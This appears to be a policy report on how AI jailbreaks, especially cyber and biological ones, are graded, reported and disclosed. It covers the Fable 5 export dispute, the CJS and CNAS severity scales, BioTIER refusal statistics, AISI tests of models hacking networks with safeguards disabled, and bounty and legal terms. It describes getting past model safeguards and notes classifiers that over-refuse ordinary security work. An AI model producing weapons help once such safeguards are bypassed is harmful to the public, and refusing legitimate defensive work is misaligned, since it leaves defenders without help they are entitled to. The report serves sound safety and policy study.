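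According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, Amazon's report had convinced officials that jailbreaks unlocking the model's more dangerous abilities were close. Anthropic's tests show that weaker models could match what the Amazon researchers had obtained, but they don't show what someone else might obtain from Fable 5 by pushing the same method further. The two sides were partly arguing about different things: the harm a jailbreak had already made possible, and what it implied about the rest of the safeguards.

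Most of the outside comment favoured Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. She argued that defenders need AI models to do this kind of work. However, Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not an independently chosen reviewer. CyberScoop judged that the capabilities in the report were not cutting-edge. It quoted Christopher Padilla, a former export control official, who criticised the administration's "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

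Several important claims still rest mainly on one party's word.

| Claim | Who makes it | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards | Unnamed sources and Anthropic | Strong, since Anthropic had every reason to deny it |
| Weaker models could do the same things | Anthropic, from its own tests | Moussouris and CyberScoop also thought the abilities were ordinary |
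| The government gave a 90-minute deadline and no details | A source at Anthropic | Anthropic also says the formal letter lacked details, but nobody else confirms the deadline |
| Anthropic refused to withdraw the model voluntarily | An unnamed official | Politico also reported that its chief executive resisted such requests |
| The new classifier stops the reported technique | Anthropic | A government centre tested the safeguards, but Anthropic reported its verdict |

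### What the fix cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

In late June, the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the export controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model.

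The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. This is a particular problem in cybersecurity because some of the people it blocks are trying to fix the flaws that attackers use. If Anthropic was right about the finding, the new classifier made defenders' work a little harder without taking anything useful away from attackers. An overcautious biology filter can also do harm by slowing research on treatments, but it rarely stops someone from repairing a weakness that an attacker could use the next day.

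### Grading a cyber jailbreak

During the dispute, developers and governments had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. After restoring access, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, on which it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank software flaws, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*

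The CJS scale has four axes. Capability gain is another name for uplift. Breadth is universality, measured by how many different targets or kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI someone needs to turn the jailbreak into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The rater adds the four scores and converts the total into a level, from CJS-0 (none) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, the rater stops there and records CJS-0. Otherwise, the rater cannot lower the resulting level but can raise it, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software or if the developer has no quick way to block it.

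Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and used it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, the finding would have been severe, because the flaw affected a huge number of systems and nobody had a patch. Jailbreaking a model to do the same thing today adds no capability, because public tools have improved and every security scanner now detects the flaw, so the score falls to CJS-0.

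By this logic the Amazon finding would also be CJS-0, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is correct. But Anthropic wrote the first draft of the scale just after a dispute in which it had argued that capability gain was what mattered, and it has a commercial interest in low scores. Someone other than the developer should check the comparison, especially when it ends the scoring at the first step.

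The score depends partly on disclosure because one of its axes is discoverability. A technique scores zero on this axis if it took months of specialist work to find or if a trusted finder is keeping it confidential. It gets the maximum score if it is public or very easy to find. A finder could therefore score a jailbreak twice, once as a secret and once as a published prompt, to see how much publication would raise the score. If the jailbreak is so easy to find that it already has the maximum, publishing it adds nothing on this axis.

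CNAS proposed its own four axes while Fable 5 was still offline. They are universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the released material is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak).

| What a rater needs to know | CJS axis | CNAS axis |
|---|---|---|
| How much does an attacker gain over existing tools? | Capability gain | Unlocks, which also covers how much harm the material could do |
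| How many requests or tasks does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| Does it still work in long conversations and agent tasks? | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much effort does an attack take? | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| Who can get or reproduce it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth is a useful addition because a serious cyberattack takes many steps. Diffusion is also more detailed than discoverability, since it separates describing a technique publicly from publishing the prompt, which is the choice most finders face. But CNAS offers no scores or weights, so two people could agree on all four axes and still disagree about how severe the jailbreak is. CNAS intended the axes for a standing government process and suggested matching the response to the risk, from blocking the jailbreak to checking users' identities or withdrawing the model.

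### Can either scale grade a biological finding?

The CNAS axes could describe a biological jailbreak, since they aren't specific to hacking. The CJS scale would need changes to its rules as well as its examples, because some of the rules make sense only for software.

The comparison with existing tools means something different for cyber and biological jailbreaks. Public scanners that could detect Log4Shell helped attackers find vulnerable systems, but they also helped owners find and repair them, so the danger fell as the knowledge spread. If a second model starts giving out the same instructions for a pathogen, the first jailbreak adds less to what an attacker can get, but nobody is safer. A rater could correctly give the first jailbreak a low score while the total danger was rising.

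A jailbreak that solves a single laboratory problem and works on nothing else would get a very low score for breadth, even if that problem was the only thing stopping a trained biologist from growing a dangerous virus. The CJS scale lets a rater raise the level for one especially severe output, but the rater would have to recognise that the answer was correct and important, which few people who test chatbots could do.

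Neither scale measures whether the people at risk can protect themselves or how long that would take. This gap matters less in cybersecurity, where they often can, but a biological or chemical scale would need to measure both. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* proposes risk tiers for biological AI that at least include the possible consequences of misuse, alongside capability and ease of access, but it presents them as a rough guide, not a validated score.

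*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed view of which biological topics are dangerous. The benchmark contains 542 prompts, written by 15 specialists with doctorates and sorted into three sets.

| Set | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance, such as ways to obtain a dangerous live pathogen | 249 | No general user, and only specially vetted biosecurity testers |
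| Biomedical DURC, such as detailed methods for engineering viruses | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology, including harmless questions about risky subjects | 144 | Everyone |

These sets could help a finder judge how serious a jailbreak is. If it unlocks only answers in the third set, it bypasses a needless refusal and he can report it openly. If it unlocks answers in the first set, he should assume it is serious until an expert says otherwise. For the second set, the seriousness depends on how much detail the model gives and who could use it.

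BioTIER does only part of the grading. Marshall and colleagues record only whether a model gives the substance of what the user asked for, so a confident wrong answer counts the same as a correct one. They say this doesn't measure uplift. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* lists tests of resistance to jailbreaks, scores for answer quality, and chemical, radiological and nuclear topics as future plans. Someone who finds a jailbreak that gives help with a nerve agent has no comparable guide.

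The results do help with one part of the comparison, whether an attacker needs a jailbreak at all. Across 52 models, the share of dangerous prompts refused ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. DeepSeek-V3.1 usually gave an answer without a jailbreak on 379 of the 398 prompts in the first two sets. The best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Jailbreaking a strict model is therefore worthwhile only if it gives a better answer than a permissive one, which it often may, since the strictest models are also among the most capable.

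This baseline can change within weeks. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dangerous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. A finder who compares his jailbreak with other models would therefore have to record the test date and repeat the test before publishing.

Marshall and colleagues also had to decide what to disclose. In the most dangerous set, they found one topic that even the strictest models mostly answered, and that most of the 52 models answered every time. They reported that this gap exists and how large it is, but identified the topic only by a code. They share the benchmark with developers and verified biosecurity researchers who request it, so developers can fix the gap, but attackers can't learn from the paper what to ask.

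### When hacking gets faster than patching

The case for treating cyber jailbreaks more openly depends on defenders being able to keep up. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they can. It describes attacks by the two models on a simulated company network with strong security controls. The designers hadn't planted a way in, so the models had to find their own.

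GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts without human help. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 attempts, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, Claude Mythos Preview, then the best model AISI had tested, broke into a much weaker network in three of ten attempts.

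AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test shows roughly what a jailbreak could release if it defeated every safeguard and left the model's abilities intact, but not that such a jailbreak exists. The simulated network had no security staff watching for intruders, and a setup error gave the models a head start, so a well-defended company would be harder to attack. Even so, the result comes close to OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" cyber capability, which includes inventing and carrying out new attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

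If a jailbroken model can find a different vulnerability in each network within hours, patching one doesn't protect the next victim. The jailbreak then gives attackers something closer to a lasting skill than to a flaw that works only until it is patched, so a working cyber jailbreak prompt deserves some of the same caution as a biological one.

Cyber defenders can use the same models to find the holes first, an advantage with no close equivalent in biology. According to The Decoder, AISI regards the period before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders to prepare. That period is getting shorter. In AISI's internal tests in 2025, open models were 6 to 10 months behind in cyber capability, compared with 4 to 7 months more recently. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded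 to the December result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. A general warning like this helps network owners even if it contains no details about any jailbreak.

### When security researchers kept their methods secret

Some computer security findings are also too dangerous to publish in the usual way. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies faced a similar decision about what to disclose, although these weaknesses were not jailbreaks.

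The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to make public and when. The joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), attributes the weaknesses to the underlying mathematics and names no affected algorithm. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and set no date for publishing them. They also said they were strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help anyone develop similar attacks.

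The reason for this secrecy is that the fix is slow. One vendor can't patch a mathematical weakness for everyone, so each organisation has to move its own systems to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods designed to resist quantum computers. The companies say these methods don't share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI originally expected their own move to take several years, but now plan to finish it in the first half of 2027. Even then, if a weakness makes decryption possible, anyone who recorded encrypted messages before the change may be able to read them. This cyber finding could therefore stay dangerous long after the repair, much like a recipe for a toxic agent.

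The public did get advice that people could use to protect themselves without knowing how the attack worked. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA), which helps protect sensitive US government systems, called for an immediate move to the new methods. Eight large technology companies urged everyone to move as soon as possible. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026), Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed but couldn't give details, and advised organisations to assume that two widely used kinds of cryptography were at risk. Someone who finds a biological jailbreak can also keep the details secret, but usually has no such advice to give.

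Secrecy also made the danger hard to judge. The NSA called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information, but on the same day it and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both may be true, since a serious weakness can take time to exploit, but outsiders can't check. The Record (2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a US briefing, had confirmed that the discovery was valid and new, which is some independent support, though it also comes from a government.

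The NSA asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised by Digg (2026). The joint statement did not announce a pause, and it defended this kind of testing as a way to give defenders time to act.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, had argued against slowing such research the day before. She argued that cryptography gets stronger when people try to break it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She still favoured careful disclosure (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). Her argument is also a good reason to keep testing weapons safeguards, because a pause would leave the search for jailbreaks to people who don't report them. There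 is less reason to publish working prompts, since a developer can learn from an attack without the public seeing it.

But cryptographers trust a method partly because many independent experts have tried to break it and shared what they learned. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The New Crypto Wars*, warns against "a permanent monopoly over discovery" and calls for faster defence and accountable institutions. If only two companies and a few officials know how an attack works, other researchers can't check whether the replacement has a related weakness. The same problem arises when a developer keeps a jailbreak to itself. Sharing the method with a wider group of vetted researchers would reduce the problem in both cases.

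## What may a finder report and publish today?

The terms a finder accepts when reporting a jailbreak largely determine whether anyone outside the company can study it. Each developer sets its own terms, and Anthropic has one set for jailbreaks related to biological weapons and another for those related to hacking.

| Where to report | Who may report | Who grades | What the finder may publish | Whom else the finder may tell |
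|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | OpenAI | Nothing without OpenAI's consent | Nobody without consent |
| Anthropic's CBRN bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Anthropic | Nothing without Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Nobody without consent |
| Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 | Anyone, with no NDA | Anthropic, which has published a draft scale | The finding, once both sides have coordinated the timing | Other affected developers |
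| Google's feedback buttons | Any user | Google | No agreed terms | No agreed terms |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Anyone | SpaceXAI | No agreed terms | No agreed terms |
| Meta | Jailbreaks excluded | Nobody | No agreed terms | No agreed terms |

"No agreed terms" means only that the finder has signed no contract about disclosure. The company's usage rules and the criminal law still apply.

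### Private bounties for biological jailbreaks

OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got answers to all ten of its biological and chemical test questions. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned a later, short-term version of this bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants submit their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign an NDA.

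In late October, OpenAI's public notice still listed GPT-5.6 as the newest model in scope, although GPT-6 Astra had come out in September. The company tells accepted researchers about changes in scope, so an outsider who jailbreaks Astra can't easily find out whether the programme would take the report.

OpenAI pays the full reward for a universal jailbreak that defeats a challenge the company has set in advance. A narrow jailbreak that solves one hard step for a trained biologist might earn a smaller award, at the company's discretion. The 2026 notice mentions only biology, so a jailbreak that helps with a nerve agent may not qualify at all.

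OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March that accepts prompt injection but excludes jailbreaks. The company may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to "user harm" and have a clear fix. A weapons jailbreak mainly harms people who aren't users, so it fits that exception poorly.

Anthropic has a similar bounty, which in 2024 offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk fields such as CBRN weapons. The company later raised the maximum to $25,000 (Anthropic, 2025). Researchers apply for an invitation and test safeguards that may not yet be public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the programme as still running in August 2026.

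The NDAs cover far more than the dangerous details. OpenAI's 2025 terms covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's terms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote them, forbid disclosing even jailbreaks that have already been fixed without the company's consent. A finder therefore needs permission to publish even a general account of a fixed jailbreak, though it would help attackers very little. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also read the NDAs as blocking reports to governments, and they find it unclear whether a finder may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness.

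Both companies grade submissions against criteria that outsiders can't see. A developer that accepts a report as a universal jailbreak has to pay for it and can no longer claim that its model withstood testing, so it has a reason to grade strictly. Users of the forum Hacker News complained that participants in one of OpenAI's bounties had no recourse if the company rejected their work.

### Reporting to Anthropic without an invitation

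Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a researcher outside these bounties has nowhere safe to take a CBRN jailbreak, but this slightly overstates the problem in Anthropic's case. In 2025 the company opened a form for reporting universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats, which its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* describes. In May 2026 it was also inviting people to email jailbreaks in enough detail for its staff to reproduce them.

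The invitation to send email appears in the rules of Anthropic's bounty for ordinary software flaws, which doesn't reward jailbreaks. In those rules, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, supports eventual publication, and promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules in good faith. But it wrote the rules for flaws in its code and infrastructure, so someone who emails a jailbreak can't be sure the promises apply.

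If they do, the restrictions do too. A finder may not tell any third party that a flaw exists until Anthropic confirms in writing that he can, and the rules make no exception for governments. He must also exploit the flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists. That limit makes sense for a database, where one record is enough proof. It is harder to follow with a jailbreak, because showing that a jailbreak is universal usually means getting answers to many dangerous questions.

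### An open programme for cyber jailbreaks

After the government lifted its suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic invited security researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of that model through the bounty platform HackerOne. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can take part without signing an NDA. Researchers may publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

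Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure, not the severity of the risk, explains why the cyber terms are so much more open than the CBRN terms. The timing supports this, since Anthropic badly needed to show the government a credible process. The greater danger of biological details is also a good reason for stricter terms, but only for the working prompt and the hazardous output. It doesn't explain why a finder should need consent to publish a general description of a biological jailbreak after the fix.

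### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google (2023) did not reward harmful answers that were already available online, which is a simple test for uplift. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, the company now excludes all jailbreaks from its AI bounty and asks people to report them inside the product.

When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but Google sent no acknowledgement and they had no way to follow the report. They could also fill in a legal complaint, which came with a warning that Google might not act on it. Neither route let them describe the jailbreak method, which a developer needs to know to block its other uses.

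The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared bug bounties in *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). It listed Meta's as covering only privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that Meta still excluded jailbreaks.

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, pays up to $20,000 for a critical software flaw. In a contact file that expired in June 2026, xAI directed people with jailbreaks to a separate safety email address and did not mention a reward. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to that address. He attached screenshots of several very harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance for a highly destructive chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply.

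This is one man's account, and he had no way to know whether the company had read his report and fixed the problem without telling him. He also couldn't prove the danger publicly without releasing the dangerous material.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's written record of risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence. Nobody has shown that this happened at xAI. But a company that ignores a detailed warning could also look worse in court than one that acts on it.

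### What has changed since August 2026

The clearest change is that OpenAI raised its rewards for software flaws in November to as much as $172,000 including bonuses, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. As she reports it, the announcement did not mention jailbreaks. OpenAI will therefore pay more than three times as much for an exceptional software flaw as for a universal biological jailbreak.

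Independent buyers pay far less. 0DIN runs a bounty programme that covers many companies' models. Its price list, *Program Scope*, lists $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak and $15,000 for extracting a model's internal parameters.

### A count of 264 AI vendors

The large developers are not typical of the industry. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, identified 264 companies from lists of AI products by the market research firm Gartner. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on bounty platforms, in websites' standard contact files, through search engines and on the company's own site.

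The researchers found no reporting channel at 96 companies, or 36%. Most of the rest ran a bounty, and others accepted reports without paying. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers split the relevant passages into 422 units and sorted them by theme. Two researchers separately coded the same sample of 100 units and mostly agreed.

Vendors usually accepted reports of model extraction (90%) and prompt injection (71%), but seldom accepted jailbreaks (27%). Only 48 companies mentioned AI, so these percentages describe a few dozen policies at most. The 36% also needs some care, because many of the companies sell data tools or applications built on someone else's model and couldn't retrain that model. Among companies that provide models, only 8% had no channel.

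Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with a public database of AI incidents. Vendors concentrated on technical flaws, while most incidents involved unsafe content. A weapons jailbreak exploits a technical weakness to produce unsafe content, so a vendor can easily classify it as someone else's responsibility.

### British advice on running a programme

In September 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI published *From bugs to bypasses*, advice for developers. The two agencies cautiously supported paying or inviting the public to find ways around safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

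They advised a developer to review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders. It should then define what counts as success and make each report easy to track and reproduce, for example with a unique number and tools for copying and sharing it. Sorting the reports can take a lot of staff time. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* also includes their warning that a company without mature security and disclosure processes may mishandle reports.

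The advice covers all kinds of safeguard bypass, and some of it needs changing for bypasses that unlock help with weapons. A tool for easily sharing reports could also leak a working prompt, so the developer would have to restrict who can open the report and record who does.

The NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, which is general guidance for software, makes reporting easier than OpenAI's Bio Bounty does. The toolkit recommends a secure web form that is easy to find and accepts anonymous reports, while the bounty requires a name and affiliation before anyone can submit. Vetting makes sense before a company gives someone special access to test a model, but it is much less useful when the person already has a jailbreak and only wants to report it.

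The two agencies left several questions open, including how to judge severity, how public a programme should be, and how companies should handle an attack that works on more than one of their models.

### Telling several developers at once

Some years ago, Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for a process through which developers would disclose significant risks and remedies to each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since brokered an information-sharing agreement among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

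A company can therefore pass a jailbreak to its competitors even when the finder can't. But it may hesitate to tell them about an embarrassing failure, particularly one it hasn't fixed, and the finder has no way to check whether the company told them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

Finders can report more directly through FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released in July 2026. It sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, which can then contact the vendors. The project is at an early stage and works only if developers choose to respond.

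CERT/CC usually publishes 45 days after it receives a report, which is a problem for a weapons jailbreak. A finder should therefore agree with CERT/CC on what it will publish, and when, before sending it a working prompt.

### What the finder risks legally

The most immediate risk for a finder is losing access to the model. Probing it for weapons help breaks most developers' usage policies, whatever the motive, and automated monitoring can't easily distinguish a researcher from an attacker. The developer may ban the account, which can abruptly end a research project. It could also sue for breach of contract, though suing someone for reporting a dangerous flaw would attract a lot of bad publicity.

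Computer misuse law is a smaller risk for someone who uses his own account. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes access to a computer without authorisation or beyond what the user is authorised to reach. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who is entitled to obtain information doesn't exceed authorised access by obtaining it for a forbidden purpose. By that reasoning, sending a forbidden prompt from a valid account probably doesn't violate the Act. But the case wasn't about AI, and a company could argue that a classifier is an access barrier and that bypassing it is unauthorised access. Someone who opens a new account under a false name after a ban is in a weaker position.

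Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under this law. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It also concerns security flaws, and some developers don't accept that a jailbreak is one.

Export controls can affect private sharing. US rules restrict technology for producing certain pathogens, toxins and chemicals, and showing it to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. The Commerce Department's rules don't cover information already public. Perversely, a researcher might need a licence to send a dangerous answer privately to a foreign expert who could assess it, but the rules would no longer apply once the same information was freely available online.

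Posting a jailbroken chatbot's output online is legally risky. Nerve agents fall under the State Department's arms export rules, and in 2013 the department treated posting blueprints for printable guns on a website as a possible unlicensed export. Export rules mostly don't restrict material from published sources, which is where much of a chatbot's output comes from, but a finder may be unable to tell which parts were already published.

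The most serious offence depends on what the finder intends or knows. Section 842(p) of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to teach or distribute information about making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence. It also prohibits giving such information to a particular person knowing that they intend to use it that way. The maximum sentence for either offence is 20 years.

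A researcher who publishes a jailbreak to warn people doesn't intend to help an attack, even if he is reckless, so the law does little to stop careless publication. Someone who sells a prompt to a buyer he knows is planning an attack could be guilty if the prompt counts as information about making the weapon. The hazardous output more clearly counts as such information than a prompt that contains no chemistry or biology.

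### Safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish researchers who follow certain rules. In the study by Piao and colleagues, 67% of the policies that mention AI contained one, compared with 18% of those that don't. But a promise that covers software flaws may not cover jailbreaks if the same policy excludes them.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre of MIT and his colleagues proposed that AI developers offer a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal one is a promise not to sue over good-faith safety research that follows the developer's disclosure rules. The technical one is a promise not to suspend the accounts of researchers doing that work. Researchers need both, because a developer that has promised not to sue could still suspend an account halfway through a test.

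Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vet people in advance, to stop attackers from posing as researchers. They also suggest a transparent appeal for researchers who are suspended. Vetting would work better for planned studies than for someone who stumbles on a jailbreak. It is also difficult in biology, where an expert is both the most useful tester and potentially the most dangerous attacker.

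In a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and another group of colleagues also proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, broader disclosure programmes, and a centre to pass each report to every affected company. They wanted the safe harbour to cover these programmes too. But a company can waive only its own claims, so it can't waive export controls or promise that a finder won't be prosecuted.

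### European and state rules

The European Union has gone furthest in limiting what a developer can do to an outside tester. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to give independent evaluators free access to their riskiest models, and not to retaliate legally or technically against them for publishing their findings.

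The evaluators must not use their access in ways that seriously endanger public safety, and they must follow the developer's disclosure procedure. That procedure can't delay publication more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the finding, unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase a systemic risk. Under the code, systemic risks include help with CBRN weapons and serious cyberattacks.

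The exception would often justify withholding a working prompt for longer than 30 business days, but it would be much harder to justify withholding a general account of a jailbreak that the developer has already fixed. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, and if bounty participants count as independent evaluators, the companies' indefinite NDAs are hard to reconcile with this limit. But developers publish their own criteria for choosing evaluators, so an uninvited finder may get no protection. Meta refused to sign the code, while xAI signed the safety chapter.

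US state laws protect employees more than outsiders. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. It doesn't give the same protection to independent researchers who have signed a bounty program's NDA.

The California law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The office must accept reports from the public too. But the definition mostly covers cases where someone has already been harmed or a model has deceived its developer. A jailbreak that could help someone make a weapon generally doesn't count if nobody is known to have used it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect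 in January 2027, sets a shorter usual deadline of 72 hours.

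## What would dual-use rules cost researchers?

An AI bounty's NDA can already stop researchers from publishing anything about a jailbreak they find. Dual-use rules modelled on those in the life sciences would require a review before the work starts, and researchers would have to leave hazardous details out of the paper and share them only with vetted readers. Few jailbreak researchers work under such rules today, so the evidence of how they affect researchers comes from a pause in virus research, export controls on hacking tools, and AI bounties. It suggests that researchers lose most when a rule stops their work or forbids them to give even a general account of it.

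### What defenders learn from published attacks

A developer that receives a private report can fix its own model. If the finding is published, other developers can test for the same weakness, and governments can compare a company's claims with what outsiders found.

A 2025 study of DNA-order screening in *Science* is a good example. DNA makers check whether a customer's sequence resembles a known danger. At the National Academies workshop, James Diggans of the DNA maker Twist Bioscience described how an industry group worked with Microsoft to attack this screening. They found that AI tools could alter protein sequences enough to get past some screening systems. Twist and Microsoft then adapted cybersecurity methods to find and reduce such risks.

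Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading chatbot models. The attacks combined simple techniques that were already public. Comparing the models suggests that some companies had left avoidable weaknesses in place, and a developer that tests only its own model can't make that comparison.

### Research that a pause stops

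The US government paused funding for certain flu and coronavirus experiments from October 2014 to December 2017 and called for a voluntary pause in similar work. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had later made exceptions for 10 of them.

Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, thinks such barriers have done lasting harm. She told the National Academies workshop that scientists know too little about the H5N1 flu now circulating in birds and cows partly because it has been so hard to study.

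This is an expert's judgement, and nobody can measure what virologists would have learned without the barriers. The pause can't be the whole explanation, since it ended more than six years before anyone found the virus in American dairy cows. Gronvall was also talking mainly about barriers to doing research. The disputed H5N1 papers appeared in full, so redacting them did not cause the gaps. Her argument is a strong reason to let people test weapons safeguards but a weaker reason to publish working prompts.

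Even a short delay can hurt AI research because developers replace their models so quickly. A researcher who asked on July 27, 2026 to test GPT-5.6 would have waited until late October for an answer if the review had taken 90 days, the target in the new US life-science policy. By then, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra.

### When export controls reached security research

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In 2013 its 41 members extended these controls to systems for delivering and controlling "intrusion software" and to the technology for developing it. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, called the aim noble but warned that the controls would keep defenders from exchanging information they needed to analyse flaws and malicious software, according to The Parallax's *Uncertain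 future for Wassenaar ‘cyberweapons’ agreement under Trump*.

The US Commerce Department proposed its own version in the Federal Register (2015). It said people could still share samples of attack code freely, but they might need a licence to share the technology for developing it. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, objected that defenders also need to know how an attack works, so that they can protect against a whole class of attacks and not just one example.

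Many of the graduate students he worked with were foreign nationals. Under the proposal, explaining an unpublished attack to one of them could have counted as an export. The proposal exempted published material, so it would have most affected researchers' private exchanges before publication.

Because of these controls and his university's caution, Grant Wilcox, an undergraduate at Northumbria University in England, published his dissertation without the pages describing his attacks on a security tool, according to Threatpost. The tool, Microsoft's free EMET, makes software flaws harder to exploit, and one of his attacks defeated all of its protections on a fully updated computer. He also avoided sending the attacks to experts abroad, who might have helped him improve the ones that only partly worked.

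The university's ethics board, not the export rules, forbade Wilcox to release the code to everyone, because publishing attack code broke the board's own rules. Wilcox feared losing his degree. The board allowed him to share the code with British security consultancies that could show they would use it for defence. Wilcox acknowledged that clearer export rules might not have changed the decision. His case shows that an unclear law and a cautious institution can together restrict a student more than the law alone.

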